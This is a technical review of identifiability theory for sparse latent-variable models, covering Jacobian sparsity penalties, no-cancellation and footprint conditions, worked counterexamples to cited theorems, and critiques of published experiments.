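Minimising the L1 norm can select the wrong model. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with x₁ = 3z₁ + 3z₂, x₂ = z₁ and x₃ = z₂. Neither footprint lies inside the other. The Jacobian has four nonzero entries and an L1 norm of 8. After a 45-degree rotation, x₁ depends only on ẑ₁, with coefficient 4.24, while x₂ and x₃ each have two coefficients of size 0.71. The number of nonzero entries rises to five, but the L1 norm falls to 7.07. The norm depends on the size of the entries as well as their number, and merging the two coefficients of 3 lowers it by more than splitting the two coefficients of 1 raises it.

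Zheng and Zhang describe this kind of bias, compare the L1 norm with two alternatives, and choose the minimax concave penalty based on that comparison. This penalty rises for small entries and levels off for large ones, so it behaves more like a count of nonzero entries.

Unlike a count of nonzero entries, the penalty also depends on scale. Doubling the range of a learned variable halves the entries in its column of the Jacobian, so the model must fix the scales in some other way. A variational autoencoder does this by pulling the distribution of each latent variable towards a standard Gaussian.

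### Rhodes and Lee's local result

Rhodes and Lee (2021) added the L1 penalty to a variational autoencoder before the theorem was proved, in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian L1 Regularization*. They knew of no earlier sparsity penalty on a generator's Jacobian. Variational autoencoders already implicitly penalise the squared entries of the Jacobian, which tends to align the latent axes with the directions that change the image most. When two directions change the image by the same amount, rotating between them leaves the squared penalty unchanged but usually changes the L1 norm.

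To estimate the Jacobian, Rhodes and Lee shifted each latent variable by a small amount and measured the change in the generated image. This takes one extra pass through the generator per latent variable. With ten latent variables, training took about 2.5 hours, compared with 45 minutes without the penalty. A model with 4,096 latent variables would need 4,096 extra passes for each Jacobian. They suggested computing only a sample of the entries. *DSReg* (2026) does not train a decoder, and averages the L1 norm of local Jacobian estimates over a set of anchor points.

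Their main test used images of three identical black dots, where the true factors are the dots' horizontal and vertical positions. They trained ten models with the penalty and ten without, and scored each one on the whole data set and on small neighbourhoods of similar images. In neighbourhoods where each factor varied over about a hundredth of its range, the penalised models separated the factors significantly better than the unpenalised ones. Over the full range, their scores were indistinguishable. In neighbourhoods of intermediate size, the penalised models also beat six existing methods, including the unpenalised autoencoder.

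Rhodes and Lee explain that a learned variable may follow one dot in one part of the data and a different dot elsewhere. Such a switch does not increase their penalty, which averages over individual points, whereas the theorem counts a Jacobian entry if it is nonzero anywhere. Using the theorem's count would not have helped with these images, though. Each dot can appear almost anywhere, so all six can affect nearly the same set of pixels, and the intersection condition fails. The penalty relied instead on each dot affecting only a few pixels at any given moment.

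### Tests of the theorem

For their synthetic experiments, Zheng and colleagues drew independent Gaussian latent variables with variances between 0.5 and 3. They generated each observed variable with a small neural network that received only the latent variables in its row of a sparse pattern. They fitted GIN, an invertible, volume-preserving network, to each data set of 10,000 samples and repeated every setting with ten random seeds. The average MCC was highest when the data met all the assumptions. It stayed stable as the number of latent variables grew, while the baseline's score fell.

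The baseline data came from an unrestricted network, so the comparison varied the mixing process. A sparse mixture is already closer to its latent variables and may be easier to undo by any method. Fitting the same sparse data without the penalty would have isolated the penalty's effect.

Zheng and colleagues also departed from the theorem's penalty by applying the L1 norm to the Jacobian of the inverse map, from observations to latent variables. The inverse of a sparse matrix is often dense, so minimising the number of nonzero entries in the inverse map's Jacobian does not in general minimise the number in the original map's Jacobian. In the linear three-variable example, the original Jacobian has six nonzero entries and its inverse has nine, because each latent variable depends on all three observations, as in z₁ = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃)/2.

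Zheng and Zhang penalised the Jacobian of the observation map itself, as the theorem requires. They used twice as many observed variables as latent ones, with 2,000 samples and 20 seeds. They again scored higher than on unstructured mixtures for every number of latent variables they tried, though this baseline has the same weakness.

Both papers also include experiments on images. Zheng and colleagues trained GIN on 25,000 drawings of triangles, each 32 by 32 pixels, generated from four independent factors: rotation, width, height and grey level. They varied four of the learned variables one at a time and judged by eye that each matched one factor. Zheng and Zhang did the same with 240,000 handwritten digits and found variables that seemed to control line thickness, slant, upper width and height. Neither paper reports a recovery score for these images.

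The triangle images fail the intersection condition for three of their four factors, although Zheng and colleagues took the results on them as a sign that their conditions may hold in practice. A pixel takes the chosen grey level if it lies inside the triangle. Any pixel that rotation can change must lie inside the triangle for some settings of the factors, and in those settings the grey level affects it too. The footprint of rotation therefore lies inside that of grey level, as do the footprints of width and height. Something else about the images or the network probably made the learned variables recognisable.

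## The assumption that dependencies do not cancel

The sparsity proof relies on mixing to add dependencies without removing any. If changing one learned variable changes both z₁ and z₂, that learned variable should affect every observation that either of them affects. This fails when the effects through z₁ and z₂ cancel exactly, so the proof needs an assumption that rules out cancellation. Papers state this assumption in several ways. Some restrict only the process that generates the data, while others also restrict the learned model.

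### Two linear examples

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent standard Gaussians, with

x₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and x₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The Jacobian has four nonzero entries. But x₁ and x₂ are independent standard Gaussians, so a model with ẑ₁ = x₁ and ẑ₂ = x₂ produces the same observations, and its Jacobian has only two nonzero entries. A learner that selects the sparsest perfect fit will choose this model, in which each latent variable is an equal mixture of the true ones.

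The footprints of z₁ and z₂ coincide here, so the support could not have separated them even without cancellation. They differ if x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂, which gives three nonzero entries. After the 45-degree rotation ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2, the same observations are

x₁ = (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)/√2 and x₂ = √2·ẑ₁.

This model's Jacobian also has three nonzero entries. The first observation now depends on one more latent variable. The second depends on one fewer, because the effects of ẑ₂ through z₁ and through z₂ cancel. Counting nonzero entries therefore gives no reason to prefer the true latent variables.

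*DSReg* describes what such rotations can do to any fixed matrix. If a row has nonzero entries in two columns, some rotation of those columns makes one of those entries zero. Any row that had a nonzero entry in only one of the two columns then gains a second. The second example has one such row, so the number of nonzero entries stays the same. The first example has no such row, and its coefficients happen to let a single rotation remove an entry from both rows.

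### What a nonlinear term changes

If x₂ is instead z₁ + z₂ + z₂³, its derivatives with respect to z₁ and z₂ are 1 and 1 + 3z₂². After the 45-degree rotation, its derivative with respect to ẑ₂ is 3z₂²/√2, which is zero only at z₂ = 0. The rotated model therefore has four Jacobian entries that are not identically zero, while the true model has three. Every other rotation that mixes the two variables also gives four, because a + b(1 + 3z₂²) is zero for every z₂ only if the constants a and b are both zero.

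When the Jacobian is constant, there are always weights that cancel the two derivatives. If the derivatives are p and q, the weights q and −p make their weighted sum zero everywhere. For the same reason, a linear map fails the span condition in any row with two or more nonzero entries.

Nonlinearity alone does not prevent cancellation. If x = tanh(z₁ + z₂), the derivatives of x with respect to z₁ and z₂ vary but are always equal, so their sum with weights 1 and −1 is always zero. In general, fixed weights cancel the derivatives of an observed variable when moving the latent variables in some fixed direction never changes that variable.

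Dependencies can easily cancel in a photograph. Suppose the lamp is steady but the camera can slide sideways. The positions of the ball, b, and the camera, c, are independent Gaussians with equal variance. The upper 300 pixels show only the ball, which appears at b − c. The lower 100 show only a mark on the table, whose position in the picture depends on c. The Jacobian of the true model has 700 nonzero entries, because each upper pixel depends on both b and c. A model with latent variables (b − c)/√2 and (b + c)/√2 has only 500, because each upper pixel depends only on the first variable. The sparser model is therefore wrong, even though the map from positions to pixels is highly nonlinear.

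### Three versions of the condition

The 2022 theorem of Zheng and colleagues combines the spanning requirement with the requirement on T*, the fixed matrix that has the same support as T. *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, by Zheng and colleagues, uses the same two requirements and calls them sufficient nonlinearity. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies sufficient nonlinearity to the map from latent variables to tasks to prove that a learned model has at least as many latent variables relevant to a task as the true model.

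*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) assumes the union rule directly. The support of each learned column must equal the union of the supports of the true columns it mixes, at every pair of matching latent values. *DSReg* assumes functional no-cancellation, which means that for each observed variable, no fixed weights make its nonzero derivatives sum to zero at almost every latent value.

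| Version | Requirement | Where it must hold | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Span and support (Zheng and colleagues) | Rows span their support, and T* adds nothing outside the learned support | At a few latent values for each observed variable | The true map and the learned model |
| Union of supports (Matthes and colleagues) | Each learned column has the union of the supports it mixes | At every latent value | The true map and the learned model |
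| Functional no-cancellation (*DSReg*) | No fixed weights cancel the derivatives | Over all latent values taken together | The true map only |

For continuous derivatives, functional no-cancellation is equivalent to the spanning half of the first version. If the rows at all latent values did not span the space of vectors that are zero outside their support, some nonzero vector in that space would be perpendicular to every row, and its entries would be weights that cancel the derivatives. *DSReg* can omit the half about T* because an earlier training step has already recovered the latent variables up to a rotation. T is then the same at every point, so that half holds automatically.

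The union rule is stricter because it applies at each point separately. In the cubic example, the rotated model satisfies it except where z₂ = 0, since the entry 3z₂²/√2 is zero there. Matthes and colleagues expect the rule to hold when the map is sufficiently nonlinear, and cite a constant Jacobian as a case where it fails. The cubic map shows that the rule can also have isolated failures in a nonlinear model. The failure does not matter here, because the rotated model has too many nonzero entries everywhere else.

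### When the mixing varies from point to point

The problem is more serious if the learner may use any invertible change of coordinates. In the cubic example, let ẑ₁ = x₁ and ẑ₂ = x₂, so that the model copies the observations. Its Jacobian has two nonzero entries, one fewer than the true model's, but ẑ₂ mixes z₁ with z₂.

The derivatives of x₂ satisfy the spanning requirement, but they still cancel. When ẑ₁ rises with ẑ₂ held fixed, z₁ rises at rate 1 and z₂ falls at rate 1/(1 + 3z₂²). The total effect on x₂ is

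1 − (1 + 3z₂²)/(1 + 3z₂²) = 0.

The weights vary from point to point, so the cancellation is exact everywhere. Only the requirement on T* excludes this model. Fixed weights a and b would have to satisfy a + b = 0 at z₂ = 0 and a + 4b = 0 at z₂ = 1, so both would have to be zero.

A copying model exists for every invertible map with as many observed as latent variables. For the three-variable pattern with six dependencies, the copying model has three dependencies. Its latent variables are usually dependent, so a method that requires independent latent variables would exclude it. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* allows dependent latent variables. In that setting the requirement on T* is demanding, because it rules out the model that a search for the fewest entries would return. Having more observations than latent variables helps, because a model can then copy only some of the observations.

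Requiring the latent variables to be independent does not fully solve the problem either. Darmois's construction, started from x₂, gives a model of the cubic example with independent latent variables and three nonzero Jacobian entries, the same number as the true model. The cubic term therefore breaks the tie among rotations but not among all changes of coordinates.

In their work on tasks, Zheng and colleagues defend the requirement by noting that J_f·T equals the learned Jacobian and that T* has nonzero entries in the same places as T. They infer that J_f·T* already lies inside the learned support, apart from special combinations of values. This is correct when T is constant, but the copying model is a counterexample when T varies. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* adds that a neural network usually starts with a dense Jacobian and that the sparsity penalty then removes redundant dependencies.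 But removing any entry lowers the penalty, even if that entry reflects a real dependency.

### Is cancellation a coincidence?

The main defence of assuming that dependencies do not cancel is that cancellation would require a coincidence. *DSReg* makes this precise for a family of maps with adjustable parameters and fixed supports. Each observed variable has a Gram matrix, whose entries are the averages over latent values of the products of pairs of its derivatives. The determinant of this matrix is zero exactly when some fixed weights, not all zero, make the derivatives cancel. If the determinant is an analytic function of the parameters and nonzero for at least one setting, it is nonzero for almost all settings.

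Take x₂ = z₁ + z₂ + θz₂³ with standard Gaussian latent variables. The derivatives are 1 and 1 + 3θz₂², and the Gram matrix is

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 + 3θ |
| z₂ | 1 + 3θ | 1 + 6θ + 27θ² |

The determinant is 18θ², so the condition fails only at θ = 0. A value of θ drawn from a continuous distribution would satisfy the condition with probability 1.

The conclusion depends on the choice of family. For x = tanh(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂), the determinant is zero for all weights, so the result does not apply. The camera example has the same problem because geometry makes the ball's position in the picture depend exactly on b − c. A relationship that has probability zero under random coefficients may always hold in the process that generates the data.

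In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues also argue that the spanning requirement needs little data. They say that if an observed variable depends on five latent variables, about five random samples are usually enough, because Jacobian rows at random points are in general position with probability 1. That is true if the derivatives are analytic and linearly independent as functions. But for tanh(z₁ + z₂), even a million samples would give rows pointing in the same direction. The argument shows that a few samples are enough if the spanning requirement can be met, but it doesn't show that the requirement can be met.

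Both *Diverse Dictionary Learning* and *DSReg* compare the condition to faithfulness, an assumption in causal discovery, where researchers infer causal links from patterns of independence in data. Under faithfulness, no independence arises merely because effects cancel. Suppose that exercise lowers weight directly but raises it by the same amount by increasing appetite. Exercise and weight could then look unrelated, and a researcher who assumed faithfulness would wrongly conclude that exercise has no effect on weight.

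The comparison suits functional no-cancellation well, since that condition concerns only the true process. Both effects of exercise are fixed in nature, so an exact balance would be surprising. The comparison is a weaker defence of the requirement on T*, because training determines how the learned variables mix the true ones, and a sparsity penalty favours mixtures in which dependencies cancel.

### Near-cancellation and a test based on rank

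Identifiability theorems apply equally to θ = 0.01 and θ = 1, but the difference matters when data are finite. At θ = 0.01, the entry that distinguishes the rotated model from the true one, 3θz₂²/√2, has a root-mean-square size of about 0.04, while the other entries in the rotated Jacobian are between about 0.7 and 1.4. Someone who ignored average effects below 0.05 would again find the two models tied.

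*DSReg* measures this weakness with a constant σ, the square root of the smallest eigenvalue found among the observed variables' Gram matrices. Its guarantee for imperfectly estimated Jacobians assumes bounded derivatives and allows errors only in proportion to σ. The cubic has unbounded derivatives, but it still illustrates the scaling, since σ is about 3|θ| for small θ, or 0.03 at θ = 0.01. The theorem on tasks by Zheng and colleagues assumes unlimited data, and they name the lack of a finite-sample analysis as a limitation.

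Even unlimited data can't settle whether the condition holds. In the first linear example, the true model and the two-entry model give the same distribution, but the true model violates the condition, while the two-entry model satisfies it trivially because each of its rows has only one entry.

*DSReg* nevertheless proposes a partial check. It estimates the Jacobian at many anchor points and, for each row, computes the rank of the Gram matrix of that row's estimates, which is the number of independent directions they span. An unknown rotation recombines the derivatives invertibly, so it does not change this rank. Without cancellation, the rank equals the number of latent variables that affect the observation. The check flags a row if the rank is lower than the number of entries in the recovered row.

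In the second linear example, every row has rank 1, but both the true and rotated models have a row with two entries, so the diagnostic flags a row whichever model the learner returns. In the camera example, it flags the lower pixels of the wrong model, which have two entries but rank 1. It misses the error in the first linear example, where every row has rank 1 and the recovered model has one entry in each. A model that passes is consistent with the no-cancellation condition but need not be the true model.

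The check also needs a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero. At θ = 0.01, the two eigenvalues for x₂ are about 2.06 and 0.0009. Errors in the estimated Jacobians could easily hide the second, or produce an eigenvalue of that size where the true value is zero.

### Allowing for cancellation in the count

Matthes and colleagues also give a condition that allows cancellation. Their sparsity gap requires the Jacobian to have strictly fewer nonzero entries in the true coordinates than in any coordinates that mix the latent factors, even after every possible cancellation. For example, if z₁ affects x₁, x₂ and x₃, and z₂ affects x₃, x₄ and x₅, a mixture of the two columns can cancel only at x₃, so it has at least four nonzero entries. Replacing either true column with this mixture raises the total from six to at least seven. They note that for single latent variables, the gap exists when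 each support shares less than half of its entries with the others.

This condition must hold at every latent value, and in all but trivial cases it requires more observed than latent variables. When the numbers are equal, the copying model has one nonzero entry per row, so the true model can have a strict advantage only if it does too. Matthes and colleagues add that the gap is intractable to optimise in practice, so training would need a substitute for it.

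## How different the footprints must be, and what is recovered when they are not

Even if dependencies never cancel, the 2022 sparsity theorem requires that no footprint lie inside another. A single global factor, such as the lamp in the photograph, violates this requirement. *DSReg* gives camera gain and overall style as further examples. Several papers propose weaker conditions, the weakest of which is only that no two footprints be identical. Whether such a condition is enough depends on which rival models a learner could still choose.

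### Anchor features

The strictest condition requires each latent variable to have some observed variables that depend on it alone. In *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2021) call these anchor features and assume that every latent variable has at least two, which depend on it through the same function. If the observations are word counts in news articles and the latent variables are topics, an anchor is a word that belongs to only one topic. The learner does not need to know in advance which words are anchors.

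Their proof has two parts. First, if the anchors are known, each latent variable has observations that are noisy functions of it alone, so no rival model can mix the latent variables. Second, the anchors can be identified from covariances, because two anchors of the same latent variable covary more strongly than an anchor and a non-anchor. This second part requires an assumption about the network's weights and requires each latent variable's variance to exceed its covariance with any other. The latent variables can be correlated, but only within that limit. If every article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, an anchor word for sport would be as strongly correlated with the political anchors as with the other sport anchor.

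In one simulation, two latent variables with a correlation of 0.6 generated seven noisy observations: z₁, 2z₁, 3z₁², 4z₂, 5z₂, 6 sin z₂ and 7z₁z₂. Moran and colleagues fitted a variational autoencoder that multiplies the latent variables by a separate learned mask for each observation, with a prior that pushes most mask entries towards zero. The model started with five latent variables, but during training the masks for three of them went to zero, and the remaining two matched the true ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder recovered z₂ fairly well but not z₁. The theorem does not quite cover this simulation, because pairs such as z₁ and 2z₁ are not exactly the same function. Over 25 data sets per setting, recovery remained good up to a correlation of 0.4 and then declined, though it stayed better than the ordinary autoencoder's.

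*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) extends the result to several data sets at once, such as gene activity in blood platelets from patients with different diseases. Some latent variables are common to all diseases and others are specific to one. The proof allows more general latent distributions and also shows that one can identify which latent variables affect which genes. The split between common and specific variables needs its own guarantee because, in linear models of this kind, a model with only disease-specific variables can fit equally well.

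Moran and colleagues say that their model does not suit images, because a pixel has no consistent meaning from one picture to the next. The photograph also fails the anchor condition, because the lamp affects every pixel and so no pixel depends on the ball alone.

### From anchors to distinct footprints

The table lists the conditions roughly from strict to weak, with one footprint in braces for each latent variable.

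| Condition | Requirement | Footprints that satisfy it but fail the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor features | Each latent variable has two observed variables to itself | {x₁, x₂}, {x₃, x₄} (strictest condition) |
| Non-inclusion | No footprint lies inside another | {x₁, x₃}, {x₁, x₂}, {x₂, x₃} |
| Difference of two | Any two footprints differ in at least two observed variables | {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₂}, {x₃} |
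| Sufficient diversity | One of three clauses holds for each latent variable | {x₁, x₂}, {x₂} |
| Distinct footprints | No two footprints are identical | {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₁, x₂, x₄}, {x₁, x₂}, {x₁} |

Non-inclusion is the intersection condition of the 2022 theorem, stated in terms of footprints. If neither of two footprints contains the other, each has a variable that the other lacks, so they differ in at least two observed variables.

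Ng and colleagues introduced the requirement that any two footprints differ in at least two rows, for linear maps with uncorrelated latent variables. It allows a global factor, as in the table's example, where z₁ affects every observation and z₂ and z₃ affect one each. A rotation of two columns can cancel one nonzero entry in a row they share, so it is sure to raise the total number of nonzero entries only if it adds at least two elsewhere. This requires the columns' footprints to differ in at least two rows. Ng and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary in this setting. If two footprints differ in one row or none, some rotation gives a wrong matrix with no more nonzero entries than the true one. For sufficiency, they also need a triangular pattern and an assumption that rules out accidental relations among the covariances.

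They tested this with ten Gaussian latent variables and between 30 and 10,000 samples. Their method scored much higher on data that met the conditions than on data that did not. FastICA, a standard method that relies on non-Gaussianity, scored about the same on both. They take this as a sign that data that meet the conditions are not easier in themselves. The control is weak, though, because FastICA can't separate Gaussian latent variables whether or not the conditions hold.

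*Diverse Dictionary Learning* defines sufficient diversity through sets of observed variables, but one can restate it in terms of footprints. Each latent variable must satisfy at least one of these clauses:

- No other footprint lies inside its own.
- Some observed variable is unaffected by it but depends on every other latent variable whose footprint contains its own. (This clause also requires that every latent variable affect either that observed variable or something in the footprint.)
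- Its own footprint lies inside no other.

The last of these is non-inclusion for a single variable. The table's final pattern fails because the footprint {x₁, x₂} contains one other footprint and lies inside two more, and every observation that depends on both variables with the larger footprints also depends on the variable with footprint {x₁, x₂}.

The difference of two does not imply sufficient diversity. Any two of the footprints {x₁}, {x₁, x₂, x₃}, {x₁, …, x₅} and {x₁, x₂, x₃, x₆, x₇} differ in at least two places, but the second footprint satisfies none of the three clauses of sufficient diversity. Both conditions follow from non-inclusion, and both imply that the footprints are distinct.

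### Nested footprints

The first three steps of the sparsity proof do not use non-inclusion, so they still apply when footprints are nested. If we number the learned variables to match the true ones, these steps show that zⱼ can depend on ẑₖ only if the footprint of zₖ contains that of zⱼ. Because containment is transitive, ẑⱼ can also depend on zₖ only under that condition. A latent variable whose footprint lies inside no other is therefore recoverable on its own, even if other variables are not.

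The rule allows mixing in one direction when one footprint lies inside another, and such mixing does occur. Take the cubic example again, with x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₁ + z₂ + z₂³. The footprints are {x₁, x₂} for z₁ and {x₂} for z₂. Let a rival model use ẑ₁ = z₁ and ẑ₂ = z₁ + z₂. Then

x₁ = ẑ₁ and x₂ = ẑ₂ + (ẑ₂ − ẑ₁)³.

The derivatives of x₂ are −3z₂² with respect to ẑ₁ and 1 + 3z₂² with respect to ẑ₂. Neither is identically zero, so both models have the same three-entry support, even though ẑ₂ mixes z₁ and z₂. More generally, if x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = g(z₁, z₂), replacing z₂ with z₂ + φ(z₁) leaves the support unchanged for almost any function φ.

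The two learned variables are affected differently. The value of ẑ₁ gives z₁ correctly, but raising ẑ₁ with ẑ₂ fixed also lowers z₂. Changing ẑ₂ with ẑ₁ fixed changes only z₂, but the value of ẑ₂ depends on both z₁ and z₂. In the photograph, someone could read the lamp's brightness from its learned variable, but adjusting that variable might also move the ball. They could use the other learned variable to move the ball, but its value would not reliably measure the ball's position.

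### What *Diverse Dictionary Learning* claims

Zheng and colleagues ask what a learner can recover when full identifiability is out of reach. They compare two sets of observed variables, K and V. Some latent variables affect both sets and are shared, while others affect only one and are exclusive to it. Their Theorem 1 states that, with a suitable numbering of the learned variables, the following hold:

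- (i) Intersection: a shared latent variable does not depend on the learned counterpart of an exclusive one.
- (ii) Symmetric difference: an exclusive latent variable does not depend on the learned counterpart of a shared one.
- (iii) Complement: a latent variable exclusive to one set does not depend on the learned counterpart of one exclusive to the other.

By Theorem 2, the support is identifiable up to relabelling, which is the third step of the earlier proof. Theorem 3 gives component-wise identifiability under sufficient diversity. All three theorems assume a density that is positive everywhere, the span condition with its requirement on T*, and a learned model whose Jacobian has no more nonzero entries than the true one.

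The intersection and complement clauses follow from the containment rule. In both, the first latent variable affects some observation that the second does not, so the second footprint cannot contain the first.

The cubic example refutes the symmetric-difference clause. Let K contain x₁ and V contain x₂. Then z₁ is shared and z₂ is exclusive to V, so the clause implies that z₂ does not depend on ẑ₁. But z₂ = ẑ₂ − ẑ₁. Swapping the labels of the learned variables does not help, because z₁ would then violate the intersection clause.

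No stated assumption excludes this rival. Gaussian latent variables have a positive density everywhere, and both models have three entries. The rows of the true Jacobian span their supports, for instance at z₂ = 0 and z₂ = 1. The matrix T is constant, so it serves as T*.

The error is in the appendix. The argument there is that a shared variable is a function of its learned counterpart, and that an exclusive variable, being independent of the shared one, cannot depend on that counterpart. Independence is not an assumption of the theorem, and adding it for the true latent variables would not repair the argument. If z₁ and z₂ are independent, then z₂ is statistically independent of ẑ₁, yet raising ẑ₁ by 1 with ẑ₂ fixed still lowers z₂ by 1.

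Also requiring the learned variables to be independent would exclude this kind of rival. For each value of z₁, the variable ẑ₂ would be an increasing or decreasing function of z₂, and its distribution would have to stay the same as z₁ changed. Only one increasing and one decreasing function of z₂ produce a given distribution, so ẑ₂ could depend only on z₂.

The cubic example also contradicts Theorem 3. It has sufficient diversity, since the footprint of z₁ lies inside no other and that of z₂ contains no other. When a footprint contains no other, the proof shows that the corresponding row of T is not entirely inside the learned support of some observation, but then treats every nonzero entry in that row as lying outside. Here the row for z₂ is (−1, 1), and the learned support of x₁ contains only ẑ₁. The entry 1 lies outside that support, but the entry −1, which the proof needs to rule out,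 lies inside. The example shows that sufficient diversity is not enough under the assumptions of Zheng and colleagues, who conjecture that it may even be necessary.

### Regions of a Venn diagram

The main illustration in the same paper has three observed variables, X₁, X₂ and X₃. The sets of latent variables that affect them form a Venn diagram with seven regions. If every region contains a latent variable, each X has to stand for a group of measurements, because three single numbers can't determine seven latent variables.

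Zheng and colleagues argue that every region is block identifiable. To isolate the latent variables that affect X₁ and X₂ but not X₃, they first compare X₁ with X₂, which separates the latent variables that affect both from those that affect only one. They then compare X₁ and X₂, taken as one group, with X₃ to remove any that also affect X₃. The second comparison relies on the symmetric-difference clause, since the latent variables at the centre of the diagram affect all three groups.

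The containment rule supports a weaker result. The central region is block identifiable because no latent variable outside it affects all three groups. Estimates of the latent variables that affect only X₁ and X₂ may include a contribution from the centre. Estimates of those that affect only X₁ may include contributions only from other regions that affect X₁. A learner can therefore separate out what several data sources have in common, but its estimates of what is specific to one source may still include some of the common part.

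### Why distinct footprints are enough against a rotation

The rival in the cubic example mixes in one direction, since ẑ₂ contains z₁ but ẑ₁ does not contain z₂. A rotation cannot do this, because if ẑ₁ = z₁, a perpendicular ẑ₂ must be z₂ or −z₂. A rotation that puts some of z₁ into ẑ₂ therefore also puts some of z₂ into ẑ₁, and changing either rotated variable changes both true ones. If nothing cancels, two variables with footprints A and B both end up with the footprint A ∪ B, and the number of entries rises from |A| + |B| to 2|A ∪ B|. The increase is the number of observed variables in exactly one of A and B, which is 1 in the cubic example, where the total rises from three to four.

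One differing observation is therefore enough, provided that an earlier argument has already reduced the ambiguity to a rotation and that dependencies do not cancel. *DSReg* relies on both conditions. It uses the nested pair x₁ = z₁ + sin z₂ and x₂ = z₂ + sin z₂ to show that its condition is weaker than earlier ones. A learner not restricted to rotations could replace z₁ with z₁ + φ(z₂) here too without changing the support. *DSReg* calls distinct footprints the weakest of the structural conditions, which is true of the footprints alone, but the guarantee also depends on a stronger starting point, the reduction to a rotation.

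### Using changes in the global factor

Zheng and Zhang deal with a global factor by adding information about it. Their example is a loud sound source that reaches every microphone. They divide the latent variables into a stable group, whose members are independent of one another, and a changing group, whose distribution varies with an observed label such as the recording session. Variables in the changing group may depend on one another in any way.

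The first partial result requires m + 1 values of the label, where m is the number of variables in the changing group. Subtracting the log density at the first value from the log density at each of the others gives m differences, and the gradients of these differences must be linearly independent. If a second condition on the distributions also holds, the changing group is block identifiable. A further theorem recovers each stable variable separately if the span and intersection conditions hold within the stable group. The loud source's large footprint then no longer matters, because the rule that no footprint may lie inside another applies only within the stable group.

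In the photograph, the label could be the time of day. The lamp would usually be brighter in the evening, while the ball's position would have the same distribution all day. Brightness is the only variable in the changing group, so two times of day are enough. A mixture of position and brightness would usually have a different distribution in the evening, which would show it was not a stable variable. Many earlier results needed 2n + 1 label values for n latent variables and required the label to affect all of them.

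The second condition is too strong as written. It requires two label values under which every region of latent space has different probabilities, unless the region restricts only the stable variables. Suppose brightness is Gaussian with the same spread at both times of day and a mean of 1 in the morning and 3 in the evening. A brightness between 1.5 and 2.5 is then equally likely at both times. Any two continuous distributions assign equal probability to some such region, so no pair of them satisfies the condition. The argument probably requires only that no mixture of stable and changing variables keeps the same distribution under every label.

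Zheng and Zhang also counted how many individual latent variables meet the intersection condition in random patterns with equal numbers of latent and observed variables. A substantial share did, even where few patterns met it for every variable. With ten of each, and each entry equally likely to be zero or nonzero, the expected share is about 68%. By the containment rule, the variables that meet the condition can be recovered without any label, as long as the other assumptions of the sparsity theorem hold.

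### The 2026 experiments

In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on 10,000 samples from processes with three, four or five latent variables. The average MCC was between 0.80 and 0.84 when the structure had sufficient diversity, and between 0.38 and 0.55 when every latent variable affected every observation. They also varied the weight of the sparsity penalty, which the earlier studies had not done. Without the penalty, the MCC was still between 0.68 and 0.73, so roughly two-thirds of the advantage over the dense data came from the data and a third from the penalty. The Hessian penalty, which discourages interactions between latent variables and has no identifiability guarantee in this setting, gave MCCs of 0.83, 0.84 and 0.78, close to the sparsity penalty's 0.83, 0.84 and 0.80.

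Another simulation seemed to support all three clauses of Theorem 1, including the false one. For each clause, the variables that should have been separate predicted one another much less well than the full sets of true and learned variables did. This may be because the usual variational autoencoder objective pushes the learned variables towards independence, which the theorem does not require.

The image experiments added an L1 penalty on the Jacobian to three existing methods: FactorVAE (a variational autoencoder), DisCo (which uses a generative adversarial network), and EncDiff (which uses a diffusion model). The data sets were Shapes3D (rendered objects in a coloured room), Cars3D, and MPI3D (pictures of a robotic arm). The table gives the average DCI disentanglement score over three random seeds, without and with the penalty. This score is high when each learned variable is informative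 about only one true factor.

| Method | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.484 → 0.575 | 0.135 → 0.144 | 0.345 → 0.384 |
| DisCo | 0.710 → 0.712 | 0.319 → 0.320 | 0.306 → 0.324 |
| EncDiff | 0.901 → 0.947 | 0.250 → 0.256 | 0.676 → 0.667 |

FactorVAE gained most on Shapes3D, but its standard deviation there was 0.120 without the penalty, which is larger than the gain. The diffusion model's results were mixed. Its DCI score fell slightly on MPI3D, and its FactorVAE score, a second measure, fell from 0.779 to 0.756 on Cars3D. Across both measures, the penalised version had the higher average in 16 of 18 comparisons. That consistency is better evidence than any single gain, although both measures were computed on the same trained models and only three seeds were used.

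The theory does not fully account for these gains, because the images contain nested footprints. In Shapes3D, for example, any pixel that changes with the object's size can also show the object's colour. Zheng and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty on the latent variables, which favours few active variables in each sample rather than few dependencies. This penalty lowered the average DCI score in seven of the nine cases.

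## Identifying groups of latent variables through the rank of the Jacobian

Describing an object in a picture usually takes several latent variables, such as a ball's horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. These variables tend to fail the footprint conditions among themselves, as size and colour do in Shapes3D. But describing each object separately only requires block identifiability, which means that one group of learned variables describes that object and nothing else. The group for the ball can still mix its position with its colour.

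In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) proved what they believe is the first result of this kind for objects. They call the group of latent variables that describes one object a slot, and assume K slots with M latent variables each. They also assume that different objects share no pixels and that no object splits into independent parts. The latent variables can have any distribution that covers the whole latent space, so objects may be correlated, as cups and tables are.

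### No pixel depends on two slots

Brady and colleagues call an observation map compositional if, at every latent value, each pixel depends on at most one slot. With the pixels in a suitable order, the Jacobian then has one block per slot and zeros elsewhere. The condition concerns the support at a point rather than the footprints, and Brady and colleagues stress that the pattern may change from one latent value to another because objects can move.

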